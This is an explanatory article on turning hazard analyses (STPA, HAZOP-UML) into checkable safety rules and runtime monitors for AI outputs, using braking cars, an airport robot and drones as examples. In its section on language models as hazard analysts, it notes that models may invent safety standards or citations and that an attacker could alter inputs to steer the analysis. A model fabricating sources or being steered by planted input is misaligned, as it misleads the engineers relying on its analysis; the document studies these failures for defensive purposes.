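# Deriving safety rules for AI outputs from hazard analysis: predicates, signal temporal logic and statistical process control

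## What a safety rule checks, and where the monitor sits

A safety rule for an AI system is a condition on the system's outputs, precise enough for a program to check. The output may be a command to a motor or a brake, a detection ("pedestrian, 40 metres ahead"), a recommended dose of a drug, a passage of text, or a tool call (a language model's request that another program do something, such as delete a file). Each of these has an effect outside the model. A second program can inspect the output before that effect occurs, though sometimes it has only milliseconds to do so.

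The rules come from hazard analysis, in which engineers write down what a system must never cause and how it might cause it. This produces requirements such as "the car must always keep a safe distance from the object ahead". A computer can check that requirement only after someone decides which measurement represents the distance, how many metres are safe, and how long the car may take to restore that distance. Some of the resulting rules test a single output. Others test behaviour over time, and engineers often write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on changing quantities. Checking limits on how often a system errs calls for statistical process control, a set of methods for distinguishing ordinary variation from a real change.

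### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking is a simple, familiar example. Sensors measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and the car brakes if the driver does not. US regulators issued a standard for it in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze have left carmakers unsure whether and when the standard will take effect.

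For *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a braking system of this kind for a simulator, and published its requirements, design and code. They warn against using it in a real vehicle. SMIRK works under deliberately easy conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary code computes the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until the car and the object meet if both keep their current speed and direction. When that time drops below 4 seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the network detects one and the detection passes some further checks, the car brakes at full force. At 70 km/h the car covers 19.4 metres a second, so it is about 78 metres from a pedestrian standing in the road when the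 time to collision reaches 4 seconds.

An engineer can read the radar arithmetic line by line but cannot read the pedestrian detector this way, because its behaviour is learned from training images and encoded in a very large set of numerical weights.

### The vocabulary

A *loss* is an outcome the stakeholders refuse to accept, here the injury or death of a pedestrian. A *hazard* is a system state that, "together with a particular set of worst-case environment conditions", leads to a loss (Thomas, 2013, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*). A car too close to a pedestrian to stop is in a hazardous state. The pedestrian may still jump clear, but the designers control the car's speed and distance, not what the pedestrian does.

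A *safety invariant* is a condition that must always hold, such as a car being able to stop short of a pedestrian. Its violation is the hazard. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) derives its invariants by rephrasing each hazard as an obligation, so "unsafe headway distance" becomes a duty to keep a safe distance. Machin and colleagues, who work on robots, assume that damage is immediate and irreversible once the system violates an invariant. A monitor that waited for the violation would act too late, so they define warning states, which the system enters before any violation, while there is still time to act.

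An *observable variable* is a quantity the monitor can read or compute while the system runs, such as the radar distance or the car's speed. The pedestrian's true position is not observable because the monitor has only estimates of it. A *predicate* is a true-or-false test on observable variables, such as "time to collision is below 4 seconds". A *trace* is the time-stamped record of those variables. For SMIRK, the trace could be a table that gains ten rows a second, each with a distance, a speed, a detection and a brake command.

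The *monitor* is a component separate from the AI model, such as a small program between the detector and the brakes. It reads the model's inputs and outputs and checks the rules. The *verdict* is the result of that check, such as "rule violated" or, in some monitors, a number for how narrowly the rule held. An *intervention* is an action the monitor can take in response, such as applying the brakes.

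The same terms apply to quite different outputs. For a language-model agent with access to a company's files, the loss might be the destruction of records, the observable variable might be the folder named in a delete request, and the intervention might be to hold the request until a person approves it.

### From proposal to effect

In the basic arrangement, the model receives inputs and produces an output. The monitor receives a copy of both, often with readings from other sensors, and checks them against its rules. Depending on the result, a switch passes the output on, blocks it, or replaces it with a safer one.

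ASTM International's standard F3269-21 describes this design for aircraft. In the standard, the model is a "complex function", and the switch can hand control to one of several simpler recovery functions. In an example from Schirmer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a drone leaves its authorised flight area, and the monitor takes control away from the complex function and opens a parachute. Schirmer traces the design to the Simplex architecture, which engineers devised so that they could safely update a controller while it was running.

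Schirmer also describes the choice between running the monitor on the same computer as the system and running it on a separate one. On the same computer, the monitor has access to internal data and shares the system's clock. On separate computers, a crash of either the monitor or the system doesn't stop the other, but the monitor has access to fewer variables and the two clocks have to be synchronized.

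Where a monitor sits matters at least as much as what its rule checks. Gautham and colleagues simulated an emergency-braking car and corrupted the signal sent to the speed controller when the brakes are on. The car then braked and accelerated at the same time, and its distance to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before that point, but monitors on the network and at the speed controller detected nothing because both parts were working correctly on a false message. This shows that a correct rule can miss a dangerous fault if its monitor is in the wrong place, though one injected fault in one simulation can't show how common such cases are.

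The choice of intervention is also a safety decision. SMIRK checks for camera images unlike those in its training data, and when it finds one it discards the detection, so the car does not brake. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) describes a monitor on a similar system that responds to an anomaly by stopping the car at once. The two systems respond to much the same result in opposite ways because their checks are meant to prevent different hazards. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard when no pedestrian is there. They judged that a driver can often make up for a missed pedestrian by braking but cannot counteract ghost braking, which can also kill.

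Everything so far concerns online monitoring, where the check runs during operation. An online monitor processes data as it arrives, with limited memory and little time. It cannot see later data, so if a rule allows the car 3 seconds to stop, the monitor may not reach a verdict for 3 seconds. Offline monitoring checks recorded traces after the run has ended. It can move back and forth through the record, use slow algorithms, and draw on information that was unavailable during the run, such as a human annotator's marks showing where the pedestrian really was. It is too late to prevent anything in that run, but the results can help developers correct the next version of the system or decide whether to withdraw the current one.

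### One hazard, three rules

One hazard is that the car gets too close to a pedestrian ahead to avoid a collision. An engineer can guard against it with one rule on the brake command, one on stopping, and one on missed detections.

The command rule is a predicate on a single output: if the time to collision is below 4 seconds and the system has accepted a pedestrian detection, the command sent to the brakes must be "brake". Suppose a software fault drops the command for one cycle of a tenth of a second. At 70 km/h the car travels just under 2 metres before braking resumes, and it still stops well short of the pedestrian. The missing command violates the command rule, but neither of the other rules is violated, because the car stopped and the detector made no mistake. Engineers would still want to know about the fault, since it may last longer next time.

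The stopping rule requires that whenever the time to collision falls below 4 seconds with an accepted detection, the car is stationary or the pedestrian is out of its path within 3 seconds. The 3-second limit is illustrative, but it is achievable on a dry road, where hard braking at about 8 metres per second squared stops a car from 70 km/h in roughly 2.4 seconds. It also prevents a collision, because a car that starts 4 seconds away and stops within 3 without speeding up does not reach the pedestrian. On ice, the controller may command full braking in every cycle while the car keeps sliding, so the stopping rule fails even though the command rule holds and the detector works correctly.

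Both rules apply only once a detection has been accepted. When the network overlooks a pedestrian, that condition is false, and a rule of the form "if A, then B" counts as satisfied whenever A is false. Both rules can therefore hold right up to the impact. Dropping the condition and braking for every radar object would close the gap, but the car would also make emergency stops for traffic cones. The miss-rate rule instead limits how often the detector may miss a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues set the limit at 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Because the rule limits a rate, a single miss does not break it. If dirt on the lens raised the miss rate from 5% to 12%, the rule would be broken, but this would become visible only over many images.

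Checking the miss-rate rule requires knowing about the pedestrians the detector missed. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* identifies such errors by comparing the detector's bounding boxes with the true ones, which a car on the road does not have. So the rule is mostly suited to recorded and labelled traces, unless a second source of information is available.

An average also doesn't show the order of events. Seven misses scattered over a hundred images matter little, but seven in a row, at ten images a second, leave the car without a detection for almost 14 metres at top speed. Borg and colleagues therefore also require that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. All these rules require braking or detection, so separate rules are needed for ghost braking, where the car brakes needlessly.

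### Why check from outside?

Proving that the detector never misses a pedestrian would be better than monitoring it. Schirmer places the available methods on a spectrum. Testing takes little effort but covers only the scenarios someone thought to select. Formal verification proves a property for every possible run of a mathematical model of the system, but it scales badly when the model includes continuous physical motion. Learned components add to the difficulty because they come with few formal guarantees, if any. Runtime verification, the research field behind most of these monitors, checks a formally stated property only on the run that is taking place. It needs the network's inputs and outputs, but not an explanation of how the network got from one to the other.

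Aviation has taken this route because its certification practice requires tracing each requirement to the part that fulfils it, and a neural network has no such parts. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (2023), on which a chapter of the thesis builds, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues treat networks as black boxes. They say a monitor should compare the networks' outputs with those of certified sensors. According to the thesis, the European regulator's roadmap sets 2035 as the target for approving the first machine-learning application that does more than assist.

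In robotics, the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS developed SMOF, a method for writing safety rules that an independent monitor executes. A robot that never moves satisfies every rule against collisions, so LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* requires that the rules also be permissive, so that a mobile robot can always reach a state in which its speed is not zero.

Using a monitor means trusting the monitor and its sensors instead of the model. A monitor that gets its information about pedestrians only from the detector also misses every pedestrian the detector misses. An independent source helps. Schirmer reports a flight test in which a conventional lidar-based detector cross-checked a learned one and reduced false detections before landing. To catch missed objects, the system must instead act on a report from either detector, which causes more needless stops.

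### Schirmer's four types of property

Schirmer sorts the properties that monitors check into four practical types. The aviation examples below are his, and the last column applies each type to the braking car.

| Type | What the rule concerns | Aviation example | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Order and timing of events | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second | The car stops within 3 seconds |
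| Statistical | Quantities computed from many values | Average altitude over one second changes by at most 5 metres from one second to the next | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians |
| Parameterized | One rule, repeated for each object that turns up | The aircraft reaches each newly added waypoint within that waypoint's own time limit | Each pedestrian has a separate 3-second timer |
| Spatial | Positions relative to one another | An emergency landing site always lies within one kilometre | No pedestrian is inside a marked zone ahead of the car |

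The table has no row for the command rule, which needs only the present instant. Temporal formulas are built from predicates like it. The types also overlap, as Schirmer acknowledges. An average over the last second, for example, is both statistical and temporal.

The four types differ in how much memory a monitor needs to check them. A monitor can maintain a running average in a fixed amount of memory, because it can average pieces of the data separately and combine the results. To compute a median over the same period, it must store every value. Parameterized rules can require even more memory, because nobody knows in advance how many waypoints or pedestrians will appear, and without a cap on their number, the memory needed has no upper bound. Schirmer knows of no specification language that covers all four types.

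## From hazard analysis to safety invariants

The three rules for the braking car came from one hazard that was obvious from the start. With a new system, engineers have to find the hazards before they can write rules, and then work out which ones a monitor could prevent. HAZOP-UML and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) are two methods for finding hazards. In HAZOP-UML, engineers go through a model of the mission and consider how each step could go wrong. In STPA, they start from the losses and look for the commands that could lead to them.

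### Guide words and an airport robot

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts apply a fixed list of guide words, such as "no" and "other than", to parts of a design to suggest possible deviations from what should happen. The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard notation for diagrams of software and the people who use it. LAAS-CNRS combined the two. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) provides guide words for three kinds of UML diagram: use cases, which describe what someone wants to do with the system; sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between person and machine; and state machines. The analyst enters each deviation in a table with its causes, its consequences and a recommendation.

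Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to 4MOB, a prototype robot from the French company Sterela that measures the brightness of runway lights. The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends monthly measurements, which people were making by hand, typically between 1 and 4 in the morning. The robot has four wheels and a light sensor mounted out to one side, which passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres a second. An operator at the end of the runway supervises the mission on a tablet but cannot see the robot.

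The sequence diagram for one mission has 15 messages. The operator loads a map, defines the mission and starts it. The robot drives to the runway, follows the line of lights, turns round, follows the line on the other side and drives back to base. Applying "other than" to the message "load map" gives the deviation "the operator loads the wrong map". The robot would plan its route on that map and might drive through a prohibited area. Masson rates the severity as high and recommends marking the prohibited areas so that the robot can detect them even with the wrong map, and monitoring the robot's distance from them.

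Applying "other than" to "move to runway 1" sends the robot to a different runway, perhaps one open for landing. To prevent this, the control tower has to validate the mission, and the operator has to check that the robot is on the right runway. Applying "no" to "follow line" means the robot strays from the line and may hit a lamp, so the robot needs a way to avoid collisions.

The full model had 47 messages and 24 conditions, and the guide words produced 1,623 deviations, or about 23 for each message or condition. Masson counts 226 of these as interpreted, presumably the ones where the guide word made sense for that part of the model. Ninety-seven of those had a severity above zero, and Masson extracted ten highly critical hazards from them. Much of the labour therefore goes into combinations that reveal no hazard. Sterela extended its requirements software to generate some of the diagrams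 and tables, which reduces the typing, but the analyst must still judge each deviation.

### Four hazards for the monitor, six for everyone else

| Hazard | Means of control | Invariant for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runway open to planes | Operating rule | |
| Battery charge not sufficient | Operating rule | |
| Lights not correctly verified | Operating rule | |
| Operator unavailable | Operating rule | |
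| Robot falls during loading or unloading | Operating rule | |
| Debris left on the runway | Mechanical structure | |
| Dangerous velocity | Monitor | The robot must not go too fast, in a straight line or when turning |
| Impossible to free the runway | Monitor | The robot's location must be known at any time |
| Movement in an unauthorized zone | Monitor | The robot must not enter a prohibited zone |
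| Collision with an obstacle | Monitor | The robot must not collide with an obstacle, including a lamp |

A monitor can handle a hazard only if it can detect the danger in advance and has some intervention that prevents it. A monitor on the robot cannot close a runway to aircraft, so the control tower has to confirm that nothing else will happen on the runway during the mission. Operating rules also cover four other hazards, and the robot's mechanical structure has to deal with debris. If an operator skips one of these duties, no invariant is violated, so the monitor will not raise an alarm.

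The hazard "impossible to free the runway" shows that an invariant can differ greatly from its hazard. If an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, air traffic controllers need the runway back quickly. The first plan was for the robot to drive itself off, but the analysis showed that this would require certifying everything the escape depends on, including navigation, sensors, actuators and battery. The robot also cannot measure its battery charge precisely, so it might stop halfway. Masson proposed instead that the robot's position should be highly reliable so that the operator can fetch it, and the invariant became "the robot's location must be known at any time".

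A robot with a flat battery in the middle of the runway satisfies that invariant, and whether the runway is clear in time then depends on the operator. Strictly, the invariant doesn't fit the definition in which violating the invariant is the hazard, because it covers only one of the conditions that lead to the hazard. Masson's other three invariants are much closer to plain negations of their hazards, and turning them into predicates on speed and distance is a separate step.

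### STPA and its four kinds of unsafe control action

HAZOP-UML works through a mission step by step. STPA, which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Its premise is that accidents in complex systems often happen while every component works as its designers intended, because the components interact badly. As Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) set out in *RL-STPA*, the method has five steps:

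1. The engineers list the losses and hazards. A broken sensor does not count as a hazard, and neither does bad weather, because neither is a state of the system as a whole.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of which controllers send commands to which parts and what feedback they receive. People can be controllers too.
3. They go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
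4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about.
5. They derive constraints that would prevent the unsafe control actions.

In step 3 the engineers check each command for four kinds of error. The examples come from the emergency-braking study by Gautham and colleagues:

- The controller does not give a command when it should. The car does not brake although a collision is imminent.
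- The controller gives a command when it should not. The car brakes although the object ahead is at a safe distance.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The car starts to brake when it is already too close.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The car releases the brakes while a collision is still imminent.

The same command can be safe in one context and unsafe in another, so the analysis has to cross each command with the contexts in which the controller might give it. Gautham and colleagues, who follow Thomas here, build a context from the values of certain variables, the assumptions about those values and a condition that should hold. They point out that a braking action that avoids a collision on an ordinary road may come too late on snow. A small context table for the brake command, based on their examples, looks like this:

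| Context | No brake command | Brake command at the usual moment | Late brake command | Early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision imminent, dry road | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Collision imminent, snow | Unsafe | Possibly unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Object at a safe distance | Safe | Unsafe | Does not apply | Does not apply |

If the analysts had left out the road surface, the first two rows would merge and the table would list braking at the usual moment as safe. But ten yes-or-no variables already give 1,024 contexts for every command, so in practice someone has to decide which variables matter.

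Each unsafe cell becomes a constraint. For the missing brake command, Gautham and colleagues require the system to brake when an object is approaching and the system "detects an imminent collision". Like SMIRK's command rule, this constraint does not cover objects that the system fails to detect.

### From an unsafe command to a monitor

Gautham and colleagues analyzed emergency braking and used the analysis to build working monitors in a simulator. The losses they consider are death or injury in a collision, damage to the vehicle or other property, and loss of reputation. They list two main hazards, an unsafe distance to the most important object ahead and an inappropriate speed. The control structure has the driver at the top, the brake and throttle controllers in the middle, and mechanical parts such as the brake pedal at the bottom.

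The braking controller brakes in three stages, two partial and one full. It sends the speed controller a status signal, with 0 for no braking and 1, 2 or 3 for the stage. When the status is not 0, the speed controller should release the throttle. In one loss scenario, it keeps the throttle on, so the car brakes and accelerates at once. Gautham and colleagues found three possible causes, and each led to its own rule and its own place for a monitor.

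| Cause | Rule | Place of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores a correct status signal | If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is released | Speed controller |
| The car's internal network delays the status signal | The time between two successive messages is less than T_safe | Network |
| The braking controller brakes but does not update the status | If deceleration exceeds D_safe, the status is not 0 | Braking controller |

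The hazard analysis does not supply numbers for the two symbols. The engineers know from STPA that a network delay is dangerous, but they still have to find out how many milliseconds of delay the car can tolerate.

To test the monitors, Gautham and colleagues injected faults into the simulation. The first was the false status signal described earlier, which only the monitor at the braking controller detected. In the second, a malicious device sent extra messages over the network. These delayed the distance and speed readings sent to the braking controller, so it calculated the time to collision too late. The network monitor detected the irregular timing. A monitor at the braking controller, which checks that the car is slowing down whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time needed to stop, also detected the fault, but much later.

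The results for the two faults support placing monitors in several parts of the car, but both faults came from the loss scenarios used to derive the rules. The experiment therefore tested whether the monitors detect faults the analysts had thought of, and could not reveal scenarios they had missed.

### The step that still depends on expertise

The weakest step in both methods is turning a hazard into something a monitor can check. When the monitor can observe the relevant quantity, such as the distance to a prohibited zone, the invariant follows from the hazard. Otherwise the analyst has to find the conditions that lead to the hazard and translate as many of them as possible into invariants. Masson wrote in 2019 that "no method has yet been defined" for this, and the result depends on the user's expertise. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* reports that the step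 before this, formulating the hazards from the completed tables, also takes a high level of expertise. The tools Masson went on to develop help at a later stage, when an invariant exists but LAAS-CNRS's software cannot find interventions that keep the robot both safe and useful.

A 2016 accident described in Masson's introduction illustrates the problem with observations. A security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a fallen toddler it had been unable to detect. An invariant such as "the robot must not collide with an obstacle" would have been correct, but it would not have helped without a sensor that could detect a small child on the ground. If analysts discover such a gap early enough, designers can still add the sensor. This is one reason Masson applied the method while parts of 4MOB's design were still undecided.

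Some of this has improved. The braking study divides the step into smaller ones, from hazard to unsafe control action, then to loss scenario, and then to a rule for one component. A second engineer can check and dispute each one. Injecting faults also lets the analysts test and refine a constraint before relying on it. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* adds structure differently, by analysing hazards according to the vehicle's mode of operation and current surroundings, and deriving the monitor's rules from the result. In both approaches, people still choose the scenarios and contexts.

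Another improvement is to use two methods on the same system. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) does this for MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients with limited upper-body strength during breast X-rays, when radiation prevents staff from holding them. Clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives first modelled the procedure together. The analysts then applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer-based systems with the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value, and used STPA for the interactions with users. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the system's state, without any component failing. The analysts turned these into requirements that make safety depend less on people acting at exactly the right moment.

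The two lists of errors overlap considerably, since omission corresponds to a missing command and commission to an unwanted one. But "value", which covers errors such as excessive force, does not clearly fit any of STPA's four kinds. Gautham and colleagues put braking that is too weak under "not providing", while Senczyszyn and colleagues put an avoidance manoeuvre that is too weak under "stopped too soon, applied too long". An analyst who took the four headings literally could overlook such errors, and a guide word for wrong values makes that less likely.

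### Learned policies

STPA needs a control structure, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning has little of one. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The resulting policy is a function from observations to actions, with no separate planning or steering components for an analyst to diagram.

Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission instead of the controller. Their example is a simulated delivery drone that must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles in a forest. They trained a single policy for the whole flight and evaluated it separately on navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. They wrote down the four kinds of unsafe control action for obstacle avoidance, treating "avoid the obstacle" as the command. They looked for loss scenarios by flying the drone in increasingly difficult conditions and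 studying the failures.

With a single tree, the drone succeeded in 100% of flights in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. The success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles that do not vary in size.

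A monitor can use the wind limit because wind speed is observable and the limit is a definite number. But the evidence for this limit is thin. All 20 baseline flights in still air succeeded, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The limit also allows a wind speed at which 5% of flights failed. Even in still air, the easiest test, the drone came closer to the tree than 0.25 metres, which is the first hazard on Senczyszyn and colleagues' list. By STPA's standards, a policy that enters a hazardous state has not passed the test, even if the drone hits nothing.

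The last step of the method is to change the training in response to the failures. Senczyszyn and colleagues added stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they left the results for a later paper. They also state that the method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario, and that some scenarios that would occur in reality may not appear in the simulator. Their work adds to STPA a way to find unsafe behaviour by experiment when nobody can find it by reading the design.

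### Language models as hazard analysts

Because both methods involve long and tedious lists, researchers have started to give the work to large language models. But a model may invent a safety standard or write a constraint too vague to test. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that restricts the model's output. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Further checks flag words such as "adequate" and "timely", which do not give a safety constraint a testable condition.

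These checks automate a small part of the step that Masson had to do by hand. They can force the model to replace "timely" with "within 200 milliseconds", but checking the wording cannot establish that 200 milliseconds is the right limit. Similarly, the slots cover every command in the control structure, but the model generated that structure, and any controller it left out has no slots.

How thorough the analysis is depends heavily on the model. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency-braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, listed 45 unsafe control actions per system on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list is not necessarily better, since it can contain trivial or mistaken entries. No safety engineers independently scored the analyses, so nobody knows how many real hazards either model missed.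 Tetteh and colleagues regard comparison with experts as the most important validation still to do.

They also applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the human engineer as controllers. The hazards included unlogged model calls and an attacker altering the system description to steer the analysis. From these hazards they derived eight rules for running such tools, in addition to 21 rules for how the model should write its analysis. When two stronger Claude models analysed the tool, their combined output reflected all eight operating rules and 18 of the 21 writing rules. For a weaker pair of models, the counts were three and 12.

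Tetteh and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules follow from the tool's design. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the models had all 29 rules in their instructions and the scoring relied on keyword matches. But models with the same instructions produced almost none of the eight operating rules when they analysed a braking system, so they were not simply repeating their instructions.

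A separate experiment tested behaviour with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. The 21 writing rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Tetteh and colleagues used their own rubric, but the size of the difference is still a good reason to give a model specific instructions for hazard analysis and have an engineer review what it produces.

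### Can the list of hazards be complete?

A guide word can only produce deviations of something in the model, and STPA can only examine commands in the control structure. This limit is tolerable for 4MOB because the robot has five use cases and works on an airfield. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can anticipate the hazards of a specific function from the function and its environment, but for a general-purpose model they would have to consider every function anyone might ask it to perform and every environment where it might perform it.

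This seems right as an objection to completeness, and it applies in a milder form to single-purpose systems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that analysts often draw a system's boundary too narrowly and overlook the organisations and people around it. They cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a prescription-drug monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. So the method can help analysts find missing hazards, but they can't tell from it when the list is complete.

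Engineers who work on dependable systems respond by relying less on the list of hazards. They first narrow the system's function. A system for medical advice has no reason to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, and if the designers make such requests impossible, that hazard disappears from the analysis. Analysts can foresee many of the remaining hazards by imagining an incompetent or malicious person doing the same job. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have foreseen what happened to Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist abuse within a day of its release.

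Designers can narrow the environment as well. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing it into small "micro" domains, each with a suitable guard. In dense traffic, a car's guard could be a radar that triggers emergency braking. On a motorway, it could be a camera system that looks further ahead and reduces the speed. Another component must reliably recognise which domain the car is in.

Defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, guards against causes of a hazard that nobody listed. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's main system mistakes an object on the road for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simpler backup detects only an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard. The backup works whether the main system misread the image, received corrupted data or failed in a way no analyst had imagined, because its rule depends on the hazardous state and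 not on the cause. But someone still had to identify collisions as a hazard. With a general-purpose language model, analysts may fail to list the hazard itself, and then no layer has a rule for it.

Layers also help less if they fail together. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If half of each detector's misses happen in fog that blinds both, both miss the same pedestrian about one time in 200. Building the layers in different ways, known as diversity, should reduce shared failures. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that a neural network and a rule-based system would fail independently, but they acknowledge that this lacks experimental and theoretical confirmation. They also concede that many guards need machine learning to perceive the hazards they guard against, which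 weakens the case for trusting the guards.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think realistic hazard analysis is feasible for AI with a specific function, possibly with new methods, and they put developing those methods first in their research agenda. For general-purpose AI they rely more on resilience, the ability to recover from failures and learn from them. This strategy is reasonable where a failure does little harm and people can correct it, but they say it does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible.

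## Stating invariants as predicates

One of the invariants for the airport robot 4MOB was "the robot must not go too fast". Masson turned it into a predicate by choosing one observable variable, the robot's speed v, and one threshold, the maximum speed vmax:

v < vmax

The formula is easy to write, but it is useful only if the monitor can read the variable, there is a reason for the threshold, and the monitor has an intervention that works before the robot reaches the threshold. Each condition was a problem for at least one invariant in Masson's case studies.

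The invariant "the robot's location must be known at any time" has no obvious variable to monitor, because no sensor on the robot measures what the operator knows. Masson assumed that the position data the robot transmits are reliable, so the operator can lose track of the robot only if the connection fails. Masson therefore restated the invariant as "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational". A monitor can check this from two variables, the time since the connection dropped and whether the robot is moving.

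Masson leaves vmax as a symbol, but the thesis explains where the distance threshold for collisions comes from. The robot must be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle that may be moving towards it at up to 5 km/h, roughly walking pace. The threshold doesn't account for faster obstacles because an operating rule bans vehicles from the runway while the robot is working. It therefore depends on people following that rule. If someone drives onto the runway, the robot may brake too late even if its monitor works perfectly.

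A factory robot from the German company KUKA carries open boxes of parts and must not tilt a gripped box beyond a certain angle. Its monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but could not stop an already tilted gripper from closing on a box. No rule could guarantee the invariant with that intervention alone. One remedy was to weaken the invariant so that it applied only outside the storage area, since parts dropped inside it would not fall far. The other was to let the monitor lock the gripper.

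An emergency stop is not always a suitable intervention. Masson cites a finding by Malm and colleagues that in most accidents between people and robots, the robot crushes a person against an object. Switching the robot off at that moment leaves the person trapped.

### Margins and warning states

SMOF, the LAAS-CNRS method for writing monitor rules, defines a system state as catastrophic if it violates the invariant, which here means v ≥ vmax. SMOF treats catastrophic states as irreversible, so the monitor has to act before the system reaches one.

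The engineer therefore adds a margin below the threshold. States inside the margin are warning states, from which the system could reach a catastrophic state in one step. The margin must be at least as large as the speed the robot can gain while the monitor reacts and the brakes take hold. If the robot can gain 0.3 metres per second in that time, braking must begin at least 0.3 metres per second below vmax.

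The model replaces the exact speed with three discrete values:

| Value | Speed | Type of state | Possible next values without a monitor | Possible next values with braking at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v < vmax − margin | Safe | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | vmax − margin ≤ v < vmax | Warning | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | v ≥ vmax | Catastrophic | 2 | Never reached |

A real robot cannot jump from speed 0 to speed 2 because it has to accelerate through the values in between. The engineer states this as a continuity constraint, which allows the speed to change by at most one per step.

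An intervention consists of an effect and the conditions that guarantee it. Braking prevents the value from rising if the robot has only just entered the margin. If the robot has been there for several steps without braking, its true speed may be only slightly below vmax, and the brakes may not act in time. The discrete value is 1 in both cases, so the model must also include the previous value.

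### Searching for a strategy

In SMOF, a strategy assigns interventions to the warning states of one invariant. The software tries assignments and passes each one to NuSMV, a model checker. A model checker is a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model to check whether a formula holds.

The formulas are in computation tree logic, which describes a system whose future can branch. A means "on every possible future" and E means "on at least one". G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". An acceptable strategy has to satisfy two requirements:

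- **Safety:** AG(¬catastrophic). On every possible future, the system is never in a catastrophic state.
- **Permissiveness:** AG(EF(s)) for every non-catastrophic state s. Wherever the system has got to, it still has some way of reaching s.

The speed example has one warning state and one intervention, so there are only two candidate strategies. Doing nothing at value 1 fails the safety requirement because the speed can rise to 2. Braking at value 1 removes that transition. The robot can still slow down to 0 and later speed up to 1 again, so both non-catastrophic states remain reachable from each other. SMOF therefore finds only one valid strategy, braking whenever the speed enters the margin.

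This case does not need a model checker, but the number of candidate strategies grows quickly. With two interventions, each warning state has four options (neither, either one, or both), so three warning states give up to 64 strategies. SMOF therefore builds strategies one warning state at a time and abandons a partial strategy once it clearly cannot work.

NuSMV's result is a proof about the model, and the model assumes that the brakes have a certain effect. If the brakes wear out, or the engineer has underestimated the monitor's reaction time, the formula AG(¬catastrophic) remains true of the model while the real robot exceeds vmax. The proof rules out mistakes in the logic of the rules, but the engineers still have to test the margin on the real robot.

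### Safe rules that make the robot useless

The KUKA robot has an arm that can extend beyond its base, and it must not drive fast with the arm extended. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, write this as (a = true) ∨ (v < V0), where a means that the arm is folded and V0 is the speed limit with the arm extended. The invariant holds if either condition is true.

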